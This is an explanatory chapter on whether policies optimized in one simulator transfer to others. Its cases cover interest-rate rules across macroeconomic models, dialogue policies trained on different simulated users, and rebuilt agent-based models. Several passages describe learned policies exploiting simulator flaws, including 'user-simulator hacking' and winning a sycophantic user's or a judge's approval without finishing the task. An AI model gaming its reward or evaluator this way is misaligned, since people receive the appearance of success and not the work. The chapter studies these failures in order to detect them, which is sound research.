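Central banks often move interest rates gradually, which economists call smoothing, and the coefficient ρ measures how much they do so. Every rule that Levin and Williams optimized for the forward-looking model had a ρ of about 1.5. This goes beyond ordinary smoothing, because if inflation and output stayed on target, a rise of 1 percentage point would grow to 1.5 points after one quarter and to about 5 after a year.

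In the forward-looking model, this works well because people know the rule. When the bank first raises the interest rate, they expect further increases and cut their spending immediately. A small rise therefore lowers inflation and output substantially, and the bank rarely has to make the further increases.

In the backward-looking model, people don't anticipate future events. A change in the interest rate has no immediate effect on output or inflation, and its effect peaks only after several years. Meanwhile, increases in the rate lead to further increases. By the time inflation responds, the rate is far too high, and the correction also comes too late.

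Levin and Williams also optimized rules with ρ fixed at zero. The rules from the forward-looking model then destabilized the backward-looking one for only 6 of the 12 combinations of weights, in each case because they reacted too strongly to inflation or output. Smoothing was therefore an important cause of the failures but not the only possible one. Smoothing was also a large part of the original rule's success in the forward-looking model. For the weights used in the table, the best rule without smoothing has an excess loss of 37% in that model, instead of 4%.

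Whether this is exploitation depends, as with the elasticity, on how far people anticipate the central bank's decisions. Economists who think people look ahead would say that the rule makes good use of expectations, while those who think people look mainly to the past would say that it relies on foresight people don't have. The builders of all three models chose parameter values to match features of US data, so past data alone had not ruled out any of the models.

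Varying the coefficients within one simulator would not have revealed the problem. Levin and Williams discuss earlier work by the economist Marc Giannoni, who looked for rules that would still perform well if the forward-looking model's coefficients were somewhat wrong. His rules smooth interest rates even more than the best rule for the original coefficients, so they also destabilize the backward-looking model and make the transfer problem worse.

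### Fault tolerance

Levin and Williams borrow the idea of fault tolerance from engineering to find out whether a compromise is possible. They start with the best rule for a model, change one of the rule's coefficients while holding the others fixed, and record how quickly the loss grows. If it grows slowly, the model is fault-tolerant, and a rule can differ somewhat from the best one without adding much loss. A single rule can do well in every model only if the ranges of coefficients that keep the loss small in each model overlap.

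With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, they do. The forward-looking model tolerates a wide range of all three coefficients. It performs best with a ρ of 1.5, but only slightly worse with much less smoothing. The backward-looking model requires a ρ below about 0.75, and the intermediate one requires an α that is not too large. The compromise therefore has to meet the requirements of these two less tolerant models, and it can do so while still performing acceptably in the forward-looking one.

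If the bank doesn't care about output at all (λ = 0), there is no longer a value of β, the response to the output gap, that suits all three models. In the backward-looking model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so the rule needs a large β. In the other two, the bank can also influence inflation through expectations, and a large β makes inflation and interest rates less stable. Whether a transferable rule exists therefore depends on the central bank's goals as well as on the simulators.

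Levin and Williams acknowledge that changing one coefficient at a time can miss combinations that are harmful together. Their results also show that the loss can rise steeply near the edge of instability. Two rules in the table have the same coefficients to one decimal place (0.9, 0.5 and 0.8), yet their losses in the backward-looking model are 77.3 and 21.5. The 581% excess is a clear warning, but its exact size depends on digits the table doesn't show.

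### Optimizing for the average or the worst case

A team can also optimize one policy for several simulators from the start. Levin and Williams tried two ways of doing this with three models. The average-case rule minimizes the average loss across the models, and the worst-case rule minimizes the largest loss.

The average-case rule did well whenever the bank cared about output. Its average loss was between 14% and 24% above the lowest possible, and its excess in any single model was at most 35%. When the bank gave output no weight (λ = 0), the average excess was between 57% and 75%, as expected from the fault tolerance analysis.

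The worst-case rule did badly in the backward-looking model, with an excess of 74% to 116% even when the bank cared about output. This happened because the search for the rule compares raw losses. The intermediate model has a high loss under every rule, so the search picks a rule that lowers that loss slightly even if it greatly raises the loss in the backward-looking model. For the weights in the table, the largest excess is 89% under the worst-case rule and 26% under the average-case rule.

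The tax example has the same problem. Revenue is always lower in B than in A, so maximizing the lower of the two revenues ignores A and picks B's best rate, 53%. Minimizing the larger of the two regrets is more sensible and gives a rate of about 69%. Revenue at that rate is 10% below the best possible in each simulator, but in B it is also about 4% below the baseline. If the government requires at least its current revenue in both simulators, the rate can be at most about 65%, which raises 50% more than the baseline in A and matches the baseline in B. Each criterion gives a different tax rate, so the team should choose a criterion before it sees the results.

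Levin and Williams optimized their average-case rules on three models, then ran them in five held-out ones. When the bank put weight on output, the excess was between 3% and 14% in one of the five and between 26% and 68% in the other four. They call this performance "reasonable (although not stellar)". The model with the small excess resembles the backward-looking model from the original set, so the other four are probably a better guide. The rules never became unstable, but they did noticeably worse than in the models they were optimized on.

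### Complicated rules and similar models

A policy with more adjustable parameters can fit its training simulator more closely, including features that other simulators lack. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) compared simple and complicated interest-rate rules in four models. The simple rules set the change in the interest rate according to inflation over the past year and the current output gap. The complicated rules also used other variables or earlier values of the same variables.

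The complicated rules typically did only slightly better than the best simple rules in the model used to optimize them, and often did worse in the other models. A simple rule that was optimal in one model was close to optimal in each of the other three. Levin and Williams found a similar pattern when they increased the number of coefficients in their average-case rule from three to six. For the weights in the table, the average excess stayed at 17%.

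Simple rules are not necessarily safe. The simple rules from 1998 have a ρ of 1, and earlier research had shown that such rules usually destabilize the backward-looking model. All four of the 1998 models assumed that people anticipate policy correctly on average, and the economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the rules had transferred well mainly because the models were so similar. Levin and Williams's results support his suggestion. The same question applies to tests on successive versions of a single central-bank model, such as the 46 versions of the Federal Reserve's main model in Tetlow's *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (2010).

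Models can also produce nearly the same results in one test and still lead to very different policy recommendations. In *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, Taylor and Wieland (2012) compared a US model from 1993 with two newer ones that differ from it in structure, data and estimation method. In each model, they simulated an unexpected 1-percentage-point rise in the interest rate, after which the rate followed the same rule. The results were almost identical. Output fell by about 0.35% within three or four quarters, and inflation fell by about 0.2 percentage points soon after.

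Taylor and Wieland then optimized rules for each model and exchanged them. They express the damage as the increase in the standard deviation of inflation that would have raised the loss by the same amount. If σ is the standard deviation of inflation and ΔL the increase in loss, this is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\Delta L}-\sigma$$

They prefer this unit because percentages can mislead when the original loss is tiny. In one of the newer models, replacing a rule with a simpler one raised the loss by 229%, but that was equivalent to only 0.04 percentage points of extra inflation variability. In the 1993 model, a 99% increase was equivalent to 2.14 points, which matters a great deal.

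When the bank gave equal weight to inflation and output, a four-coefficient rule from the 1993 model lost 7.18 points in the model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. The 2007 model's own rule lost 2.71 points in the 1993 model. The rules lost points because the models differ about other shocks, such as a jump in wages or a fall in investment, and a rule has to respond to all of them. The models agree about an unexpected interest-rate change, but that is only a small part of what a policy depends on.

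Mismatched inputs may also cause some of the damage. The 1993 model measures the output gap from a steady trend, while the two newer ones measure it from the output the economy would have if prices adjusted immediately. Taylor and Wieland replaced the gap in a three-coefficient rule with the growth of output relative to its trend, which means much the same in all three models. The damage from moving the rule from the 1993 model to the Smets–Wouters model fell from 5.41 to 0.66 points, and the damage in the opposite direction fell from 3.20 to 1.05. However, even in the models they came from, the new rules were worse than the best four-coefficient rules, by 1.61 and 0.76 points respectively.

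Regret also depends on which policies the tested policy is compared with. Rules with only two coefficients, for current inflation and the output gap, seemed very robust, as none did more than 0.86 points worse than the best two-coefficient rule in the new model. But the Smets–Wouters model's two-coefficient rule did 2.64 points worse than the best four-coefficient rule in the 1993 model. It transferred well partly because it missed much of the possible improvement to begin with.

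### Finding the cause of a failure

A failed test means that the policy depends on something the two simulators treat differently. Once the team has ruled out problems with units, inputs and translation, it can run experiments to find that difference.

The team first optimizes a new policy of the same kind in B. If the best policy there barely beats the baseline, no such policy could have repeated the gain from A, and the team only has to explain any loss. If the new policy does clearly better than the old one, the team also runs it in A. If it does well in both simulators, like the 53% tax rate, it is a candidate to replace the original. If each policy does badly in the other simulator, the simulators support conflicting policies, and the team has to look for the reason.

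To find which feature of the policy causes the loss, the team next changes the original policy one feature at a time, for example by removing the smoothing from an interest-rate rule, and scores each version in both simulators. If removing a feature eliminates both the gain in A and the loss in B, that feature is the likely cause. If removing it eliminates only the loss in B, the team has found a better policy. If no single feature makes much difference, several may be causing the loss together, and the team has to change them in combination. A neural network has no such features to remove, but the team can look for the point in an episode where the two simulators begin to diverge and examine what the policy was doing there.

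A policy can also fail because of an input. Levin and colleagues tested rules that respond to forecasts and asked which model should supply them. With λ = 1, one rule's excess loss in the 1993 model was only 3% when that model supplied the forecasts, but 32% when the forecasts came from the model used to optimize the rule. The rule's coefficients had transferred well, and most of the excess loss in the second case came from the forecasts.

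Once the team suspects an assumption, it changes that assumption in A to match B and scores the frozen policy in A again. If the policy now fails in A too, as the winning policy in the invented example did once workers could choose their hours every year, the team has found the cause. If the score barely changes, the suspicion was wrong. If it falls only part of the way, other differences matter as well. The team can check the result by putting A's assumption into B, which should make the policy succeed there.

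This identifies the assumption responsible, but it doesn't show which simulator is right. Raising the elasticity in A from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts revenue at the 87% rate from 64 coins to 14, just as correcting the working hours did in the other example. That example is plainly exploitation, because nobody would defend the assumption that workers never reconsider their hours, but the builders who chose an elasticity of 0.1 may have had good evidence for it. In a dispute like this, the team should find the elasticity at which the policy stops beating the baseline, then look for evidence about whether the real elasticity is above or below it. Until it has that evidence, it can choose a policy that does acceptably under both assumptions or keep the existing one.

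If the assumption was wrong, the team corrects it in A, optimizes a new policy there and runs that policy in B. A new failure involving a different feature suggests another error, so the team looks for the cause again. A success is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a success on the first attempt, because the team has now used B to correct A, and B is no longer held out.

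## How learned policies fare with unfamiliar simulated people

Some interest-rate rules failed because the people in the second model didn't look ahead. Conversation systems allow more direct tests of what happens when simulated people change, because nearly everything else can stay the same. In these systems, the policy is the strategy for choosing what to ask or say next, and the agent model is the simulated user, which makes up most of the simulator.

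### Three models of the same travellers

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues questioned the usual practice of training and testing a strategy on the same simulated user. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded dialogues, in which 97 people booked flights, hotels and cars through four automated systems. The Bigram model chooses a response based only on how often each one followed the system's last action in the recordings. The Levin model allows only responses that make sense after the system's action, such as giving a date when asked for one. The Pietquin model adds a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

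The policy had to book a one-way flight, for which it needed the origin, destination, date and time. Each item could be unknown, known or confirmed, so there were 3⁴ = 81 possible situations. In each turn, the system could ask for an item, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning London in passing, or leave it out. With four items, that made 255 combinations, plus hanging up.

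Schatzmann and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each turn, it moves the estimate towards the reward r just received plus the best estimate for the next situation, s′:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The step size α shrinks with experience, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. In training, the system lost 1 point for each action and earned 20 for a completed booking. For the evaluation, Schatzmann and colleagues used a finer scale that also rewards partial success. The system earns 25 points for each item it learns and another 25 for each item it confirms, and loses 1 point for every action. A perfect dialogue scores a little under 200.

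The Bigram policy scored 129.9 on the user model it was trained on. The best of the four handcrafted systems had scored 108.2 in the recordings, so the learned policy looked 20% better. The same policy scored 62.9 on the Pietquin model, which is less than a system could score by quickly learning all four items and never confirming any of them.

The policy failed because it relied on implicit confirmations. In the recordings, users often spoke after a turn that contained one, presumably because the same turn also asked a question. The Bigram model can't distinguish such turns from those with only an implicit confirmation, so its simulated user often responds to both. In many situations, the policy learned to give an implicit confirmation and nothing else. Simulated users in the Levin and Pietquin models rarely respond to that, especially when the system has understood them correctly, so the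 policy often wasted several turns repeating itself.

The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models also worked on the Bigram model, where all three policies' scores were statistically indistinguishable. These two policies rely more on explicit confirmations, which the Bigram user also answers. Schatzmann and colleagues conclude that a policy learned on a good user model generalizes well. Their result also means that success on a held-out simulator is weak evidence if its users are easier to deal with than those in training. For example, they would have learned almost nothing about the Pietquin-trained policy by testing it only on the Bigram model.

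The figure of 108.2 comes from real people in the recordings, so it is not a baseline in the sense of the previous section. Nobody ran the handcrafted systems on the three user models. Comparing policies within the Pietquin model is more reliable, and the policy trained on that model scored more than twice as high there as the Bigram policy.

Schatzmann and colleagues also tested the policies without a simulator. They measured how closely the system's behaviour in each of 643 recorded dialogues resembled a learned policy, then correlated the resemblance with the dialogue's score. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the Bigram policy, the same order as in simulation. They dismiss the last figure as statistically insignificant, but their threshold of 0.195 is right for about 100 dialogues. For 643 it would be about 0.08, so the Bigram policy's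 correlation is significant too.

### A rule-based user and a neural one

In 2018, the standard simulated user for training dialogue systems followed handwritten rules and kept an agenda, a list of things it still had to say. That year, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues built a simulated user from a neural network that learned its behaviour from 1,609 recorded dialogues about restaurants (*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*). They trained five policies on each simulator for 4,000 dialogues and tested all ten policies on both.

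| Policies trained on | Success with the rule-based user | Success with the neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural user | 94.0% | 96.6% |

Part of the fall from 99.5% to 45.5% may come from errors in interpreting language rather than from human behaviour. The rule-based user passes its meaning to the system directly, for example as "area = north", while the neural user writes sentences that another program has to interpret. Policies trained on the rule-based user never encountered that program's mistakes during training.

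The policies trained on the neural user transferred well, but less so with further training. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, their average success with the neural user rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, while their success with the rule-based user fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, with a drop in all five training runs. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the policies were learning to exploit the neural user's shortcomings. Testing on a held-out simulator at several points in training can therefore show when this begins, but a team that uses those results to decide when to stop training needs another simulator for the final test.

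Kreyssig and colleagues then tested four policies on people recruited online, in 250 dialogues each. From the policies trained on each simulator, they chose the one that did best with the neural user and the one that did best with the rule-based user. In that order, the two trained on the neural user succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of dialogues, and the two trained on the rule-based user in 90.0% and 88.5%. In both pairs, the policy chosen for its score on the simulator it wasn't trained on did better with people. This result is encouraging, but the differences are only about 1.5 points, and chance could easily produce them with 250 dialogues per policy.

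The size of the gap is more informative. The best policy trained on the rule-based user had succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with the neural user, against 98.0% for the best policy trained there. With people, the same two policies were at 90.0% and 91.8%. The held-out simulator had put them in the right order but greatly exaggerated the difference. (People also had an easier task, because a suitable restaurant always existed.)

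### Six simulated diners

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained one policy on each of six simulated users, then tested every policy on every simulated user 200 times. Three of the simulated users follow handwritten rules and differ only in whether they produce sentences from templates, by retrieving them from recorded dialogues, or with a neural network. The other three learned their behaviour from recordings. Two of these also use templates or retrieved sentences, while the third uses a single network for everything. Shi and colleagues also had 100 people try each policy and say whether it had solved their problem, with "partially" counting as half.

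| Policy trained on | Success on its own simulator | Average success on the other five | Solved with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned behaviour, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned behaviour, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
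| Learned behaviour, single network | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

Scores on the training simulator barely predict which policy people would prefer. The policy that did best with people ranked fifth of six on its own simulator, and the policy with the highest simulator score, 99.0%, ranked fifth with people. Across the six policies, the rank correlation with the results for people is −0.09 for the first column and 0.83 for the second. Six policies are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, but the difference is large.

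As in 2018, the policies did better with real people than their held-out scores suggested. The three policies trained on learned behaviour succeeded in only 20% to 36% of dialogues with the rule-based users, but they solved 61% to 82% of real people's problems.

Shi and colleagues traced these failures to policies trained on learned simulated users having less practice in answering when a user asks whether there is anything else, such as another restaurant. Real users sometimes ask this. The rule-based simulated users have an explicit rule for it, but the learned ones follow the main paths in the recordings and ask it less often. In 2018 the simulator learned from data had produced the better policies, whereas in 2019 the handwritten ones did. So neither way of building a simulated user is safer in general, and the result depends on which behaviours the user shows.

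A change in wording alone can also sharply lower a policy's success rate. The policy trained on rules and templates succeeded in 97.5% of dialogues with its own simulated user, but in only 54.0% when the same rules were paired with retrieved sentences, which use about twice as many different words. The policy trained on retrieved sentences did no worse with the template user, succeeding in 96.0% of dialogues. The 2005 results showed the same asymmetry for confirmations.

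The simulated user that seems most human doesn't necessarily train the best policy. Shi and colleagues asked ten volunteers to read simulated dialogues, and the volunteers gave their highest overall rating, 4.74, to the learned user with templates. The rule-based user with retrieved sentences was rated 3.74 but produced the best policy. Templates are fluent, coherent and pleasant to read, but they give a policy little practice with the ways people really phrase things.

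### Simulator collapse

Today the simulated user is usually a large language model told to play a customer, a patient or a student. This removes many of the old limits on vocabulary and topic, but the model's behaviour can still be narrow. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a model that plays people responding to a Reddit post and, over many attempts, agrees or disagrees for very similar reasons.

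Mode collapse is a model's tendency to keep producing its most typical response when many others are plausible. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that it undermines training against a single language-model user. The policy learns narrow strategies that work on the simulated user's dominant behaviour, then does badly with unseen simulators and real people. The researchers call this failure simulator collapse and give a theoretical account of it alongside their experiments.

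A short calculation shows why the search behaves this way. Let q(u) be the share of simulated users of type u, and s(π, u) the chance that policy π succeeds with that type. The simulated score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_u q(u)\,s(\pi,u)$$

Suppose one type makes up a share 1 − ε of the simulated users. Failing with everyone else then lowers a policy's overall success rate by at most ε. Such a policy still has a higher overall success rate than one that always succeeds with everyone else if its success rate with the dominant type is higher by more than ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 5%, a lead of about 5.3 percentage points is enough.

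A hypothetical fundraising system can either open with a moving story or first ask what the listener cares about. The story always works on half of real people and never on the other half. Asking first works on 80% of each group, and the rest lose patience. Asking first is therefore the better policy with real people, succeeding 80% of the time compared with 50% for the story. But if 95% of the simulated users are the kind who respond to stories, the story will succeed 95% of the time in simulation, and a search for the best policy there will choose it.

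Yu and colleagues test two remedies, Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training. In Verbalized Sampling, the language model that simulates the user writes out a distribution of possible responses, and the program draws one of them, so less typical responses come up more often. Co-Training replaces the fixed user with a population of simulated users that learn alongside the policy, which makes it harder for the policy to specialize in any one of them.

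The experiments used three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which the policy tries to persuade someone to donate to charity; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and CooperBench, which tests cooperation. Verbalized Sampling raised success on held-out simulators by up to 9% compared with training against a single simulated user, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar improvement. Policies trained with either method also kept a variety of strategies, which policies trained against a single simulated user lost.

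Verbalized Sampling can only draw out behaviour that the language model can produce. In Co-Training, the policy and the simulated user learn together, so both may find ways to exploit the task, a risk that Shi and colleagues mention in connection with earlier systems. The simulated users could then become more varied without becoming more like people, though the gain with real people is somewhat reassuring.

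*LOGIGEN* (2026) tried a simpler way to vary the simulated user's behaviour. It trained two policies with the same language model as the user, one at a low temperature and the other at a high temperature. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The policy trained with the more predictable, low-temperature user earned higher rewards sooner. *LOGIGEN* interprets this as "user-simulator hacking", although a predictable user is also easier to serve. After further tests that included a different language model as the user, it concludes that more varied users reduce the problem. However, a higher temperature only varies one model's responses, and *LOGIGEN* recommends mixing different models in future.

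### Policies that transfer

A learned policy can still improve results with unfamiliar simulated users. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy to take the initiative in conversations and tested it on six simulated users, including some that were not used in training. All six had the same scenarios but differed greatly in strictness, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never accepted a proposal from the untrained models. Training improved the results with all six, and the average gain in acceptance was 15.5% for a smaller model and 13.8% for a larger one.

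*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that a persuasion policy transferred to simulated listeners not used in its training. This may be partly because the paper models several sources of resistance, such as entrenched beliefs and threats to a person's identity, which call for different strategies.

The choice of training simulator also matters. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulated user from human conversations and trained it to show 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Across eight environments, policies trained with this user beat policies trained with GPT-5.5, a much more general model, as the user. They did so with all nine simulated users that were new to both groups. This fits the argument of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) that good assistants make poor simulated users, because they are trained to write complete, orderly messages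 and real users often don't. *UserRL* (2025) found that stronger simulated users such as GPT-4o helped training, but a simulated user that makes training go smoothly may still prepare the policy badly for other users.

A fall in score with a new user can also mislead. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained policies with a forthcoming simulated user and tested them with a version of the same user that withheld some information. Under a standard training method, success fell by 11.2 percentage points for a model with 2 billion parameters and by 10.9 for one with 4 billion. The two falls look alike, but they have different causes. On the reticent user, the smaller model scored 63.7% after training with the forthcoming user and 72.0% after training with the reticent one, so most of its fall came from training with the wrong user. For the larger model, the figures were 74.6% and 74.8%. Its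 policy had lost almost nothing by training with the wrong user, and the reticent user was simply harder to serve. (The results for the larger model come from single training runs.)

### Which simplifications policies exploit

The clearest exploitation in these experiments involves overly cooperative simulated people. The Bigram user responded to remarks that need no response, and the search built a strategy on this. In *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) expect policies to exploit language-model users in the same way. A simulated patient volunteers every symptom, so a medical policy need not learn to ask good questions. A simulated student understands any explanation, so a tutor need not learn to explain. A simulated shopper accepts the first decent espresso machine because its instructions give no reason to keep looking. Lin and Tomlin observed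 this behaviour in conversations with language models but did not train policies on it. There is reason for caution about their expectation, because training with an overly forthcoming user hardly harmed the larger model in *Not Every User Says It All*.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists sycophancy, low diversity and a tendency to drift out of character among the faults that simulated users inherit from assistants. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if the simulated user agrees with the system's mistakes, the policy may learn to win approval without completing the task. The same can happen when a language model grades the conversation, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different models as judges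 in training and in testing. A team that changed the simulated user but kept the judge would not detect a policy that had merely learned to score well with that judge.

Behaviour missing from a simulator harms a policy differently from an error that the policy can exploit. The policies that couldn't handle "anything else?" weren't rewarded for failing at it. The question seldom came up in training, so the quality of their answers had little effect on which policy the search chose. Longer training on the same simulator wouldn't fix this, but it wouldn't necessarily make it worse, as it does when a policy is exploiting an error.

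Simulated people who are too difficult pose less danger, because a policy can't exploit their stubbornness to raise its score. They are more likely to lead to wasted effort. A system trained on users who mishear everything would still succeed with users who hear perfectly well, but it would confirm every detail unnecessarily. A held-out test would reveal this waste if the team measured regret, but not if it measured only the success rate.

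Schatzmann and colleagues also found that all three learned policies opened the conversation by asking for the origin, destination, date and time at once, a weakness their cross-evaluation could not expose. On average, the policies asked for more than 90% of the items they didn't yet know, while the handcrafted systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Real travellers would probably misunderstand more often or hang up, and the speech recognizer would make more mistakes. But the three user models were all fitted to the same recordings, and none penalized asking for too much at once, so the strategy looked efficient on all of them.

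## What makes two simulators independent

Two simulators can differ in most respects and still share the one mistake that a policy exploits, as with the three simulated travellers. It is therefore more useful to ask whether they are independent with respect to a particular error than whether they are independent in general. They are independent with respect to an error if learning that one group of builders made it doesn't raise the probability that the other group made it too.

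### Independence relative to an error

In the invented tax example, the worker chose hours once per episode, and a policy that charged nothing in year one and 90% afterwards raised 810 coins. Suppose the builders' written description has workers choosing their hours every year, and the once-per-episode choice was a programming mistake. A second team that programs the same description from scratch will probably not repeat the mistake, and the policy will then raise only 81 coins in its simulator. But if the description itself has workers choosing once per episode, the second team will program it that way too, and the policy will raise 810 coins again.

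Now suppose the second team keeps the program but replaces the theory of behaviour, so that workers follow a rule fitted to survey answers instead of weighing income against effort. The program still lets workers decide only once per episode, so the policy still raises 810 coins as long as untaxed workers work full time. The new theory might expose other mistakes, such as workers who react too weakly to high taxes, but it can't expose this one.

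A second simulator exposes errors only in what it does not share with the first. Rewriting the same equations in new code exposes coding errors but not a wrong theory of behaviour, while implementing a new theory in the same codebase exposes a wrong theory but not coding errors.

| What both simulators share | An error that both would contain | What the second simulator can still expose |
|---|---|---|
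| Code and libraries | A decision that runs once per episode instead of once a year | A wrong theory of behaviour or unrepresentative data, if the builders replaced those parts |
| Authors | Something the authors never thought of, such as tax evasion | Coding slips, if they rewrote the program, and assumptions they doubted enough to vary |
| Calibration data | Missing behaviour that the records don't contain | Coding slips, and assumptions on which theories differ although they fit the records equally well |
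| Behavioural theory | People who anticipate policy better than real people do | Coding slips, numerical quirks and parameter values from unrepresentative data |
| Numerical method | Gains that depend on the length of a time step or the order in which people act | A wrong theory, unrepresentative data and most coding slips |
| Welfare measure | A reward for something that doesn't make people better off | Any error in how people respond to the policy |

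A shared language model belongs in the row for code. If the same model simulates the people in both simulators, its tendencies appear in both, even if its instructions differ greatly.

A transfer test requires the same welfare measure in both simulators, so it can miss flaws in the measure itself. Equality times productivity, for example, is calculated from coins and leaves out effort, so a schedule that exhausted the workers could score well in every simulator that used that measure. After running the test with the shared measure, the team can rescore the same runs with one that somebody else designed.

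### Versions of one program

The weakest kind of second simulator is the same program with different parameter values, as in Trott and colleagues' sensitivity test. It can show that a policy depends on the exact value of a parameter, but it keeps every assumption the designers didn't vary.

The Federal Reserve's FRB/US model illustrates how much such a test can miss. The Fed's staff have used this model of the US economy for forecasts and policy advice since July 1996, revising it continually. Tetlow retrieved 46 versions from the archive, four for each full year up to October 2007, and compared their sacrifice ratios, the extra unemployment over five years needed to lower inflation permanently by one percentage point. When he ran the 2007 version from the economic conditions of each of the 46 dates, the ratio stayed between about 3.3 and 3.8. When he used the version that the staff had at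 each date, it ranged from about 2¼ in the 1990s to more than 5½ between 2004 and 2006. The ratio would have seemed well established to someone who varied only the starting conditions in the 2007 version.

The staff changed the model largely because events surprised them. In July 1996, the model predicted growth of 2.2% over the following year. Growth was 4.0%, but inflation was lower than forecast. Early versions attributed nearly all such surprises to demand, and stronger demand should have pushed inflation up. As the surprises continued, the staff rewrote the supply side so that unexpected growth could also raise the estimate of how much the economy could produce.

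These revisions changed the best interest-rate rules considerably. The Taylor rule sets the rate according to inflation and the output gap. The best Taylor rule for the December 1998 version raises the rate by 0.33 points for each point of the output gap, while the best one for the October 2007 version raises it by 1.17 points. Tetlow chose these two versions because they were among the most different, and ran each version's best rules in the other. The table shows each rule's loss as a multiple of the loss under the best Taylor rule for the version in which he ran it.

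| What the rule responds to | 1998 version, own rule | 1998 version, 2007 rule | 2007 version, own rule | 2007 version, 1998 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the output gap (Taylor rule) | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Inflation and the change in unemployment | 1.19 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Wage growth and the output gap | 0.92 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 3.22 |
| Inflation and last quarter's interest rate | 1.44 | 23.0 | 4.51 | 7.57 |

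The rule in the last row ignores output and unemployment, and it fails badly. Tetlow attributes this to the data as well as the equations. He optimized the 1998 rules against economic shocks from 1981 to 1995, which were mostly changes in demand. These move output and inflation in the same direction, so a central bank that stabilizes one also stabilizes the other. The shocks for the 2007 rules came from 1988 to 2002 and included the productivity boom of the late 1990s, which raised output without raising inflation. A rule that responds only to inflation does little to steady output in such a period.

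So one institution's successive versions can expose a policy that depends on beliefs the staff later gave up, but not one that depends on beliefs they kept. In all the versions Tetlow ran, households and firms forecast the economy with a small statistical model. They update their views of long-run inflation and interest rates, but the model's other coefficients stay the same when the central bank adopts a new rule. Tetlow argues that this is reasonable because the rules he studied don't depart far enough from actual policy to change how people form expectations. He may be right, but comparing the 46 versions couldn't show that he was wrong. FRB/US can also run with perfect foresight, in which people know what is coming. Scoring a rule under both settings would change the theory while keeping the same code, and it would test the assumption about expectations that Tetlow's comparison can't.

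Models with different theories fitted to the same records, like the three simulated travellers, are more independent than this. They can reveal errors where the theories disagree, but not gaps in the records.

### Rebuilding a published model

Programming a published model again provides a different kind of separation. Social scientists have done this with agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules. None of the following exercises tested an optimized policy, but they show the kinds of mistakes that a rebuild catches.

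In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce one program's results in another. The first was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, a grid of villages that each have several cultural traits. A village sometimes copies a trait from a neighbour, more often if the two are already alike. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the result is the number of distinct cultural regions left. The second was Sugarscape, a much larger artificial world in which people move around, eat, trade and fight. The team switched off movement, put a person on every cell and installed Axelrod's rule for copying traits.

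In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two programs gave statistically indistinguishable results. The exception was a 20-by-20 grid, where Axelrod's program ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. The likely cause was a difference the team had noticed but thought too small to matter. Sugarscape shuffles the list of villages and lets each act once before shuffling again, while Axelrod's program picks a village at random every time, so some act twice before others act at all. When the team used Axelrod's method in Sugarscape, the discrepancy disappeared. A policy optimized in either program could have exploited this detail, and neither a new theory nor new data would have revealed it.

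Researchers usually treat two programs as equivalent if a statistical test finds no significant difference. Axtell and colleagues also warn that a test on only a few runs will rarely find one, so a careless comparison makes a finding of equivalence more likely. They suggest presuming instead that the programs differ by more than a stated percentage, and requiring evidence against that.

Aligning two simulators in this way removes the differences that a held-out test needs. Once Sugarscape used Axelrod's rule and its agents could not move, it could no longer provide evidence about the theory. The team then switched movement back on, and the average number of regions on a comparable run fell from 21.3 to 1.1. It makes sense to test policies in the same order, first aligning the second simulator with the training simulator to look for coding errors, then restoring its own assumptions and scoring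 the policy again. Alignment took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37, though the model was very simple and its author was available to answer questions.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, found a gap in the published description of a model by programming the model twice. In that 2001 model, each of 100 individuals has a numerical tag and a tolerance, and donates to a stranger if their tags differ by no more than the tolerance. Individuals with higher scores leave more offspring. The original article reported that individuals with two chances to donate per generation donated 4.3% of the time. Both new programs gave 42.6%. With three or more chances, all the programs agreed closely, at 73% to 79%.

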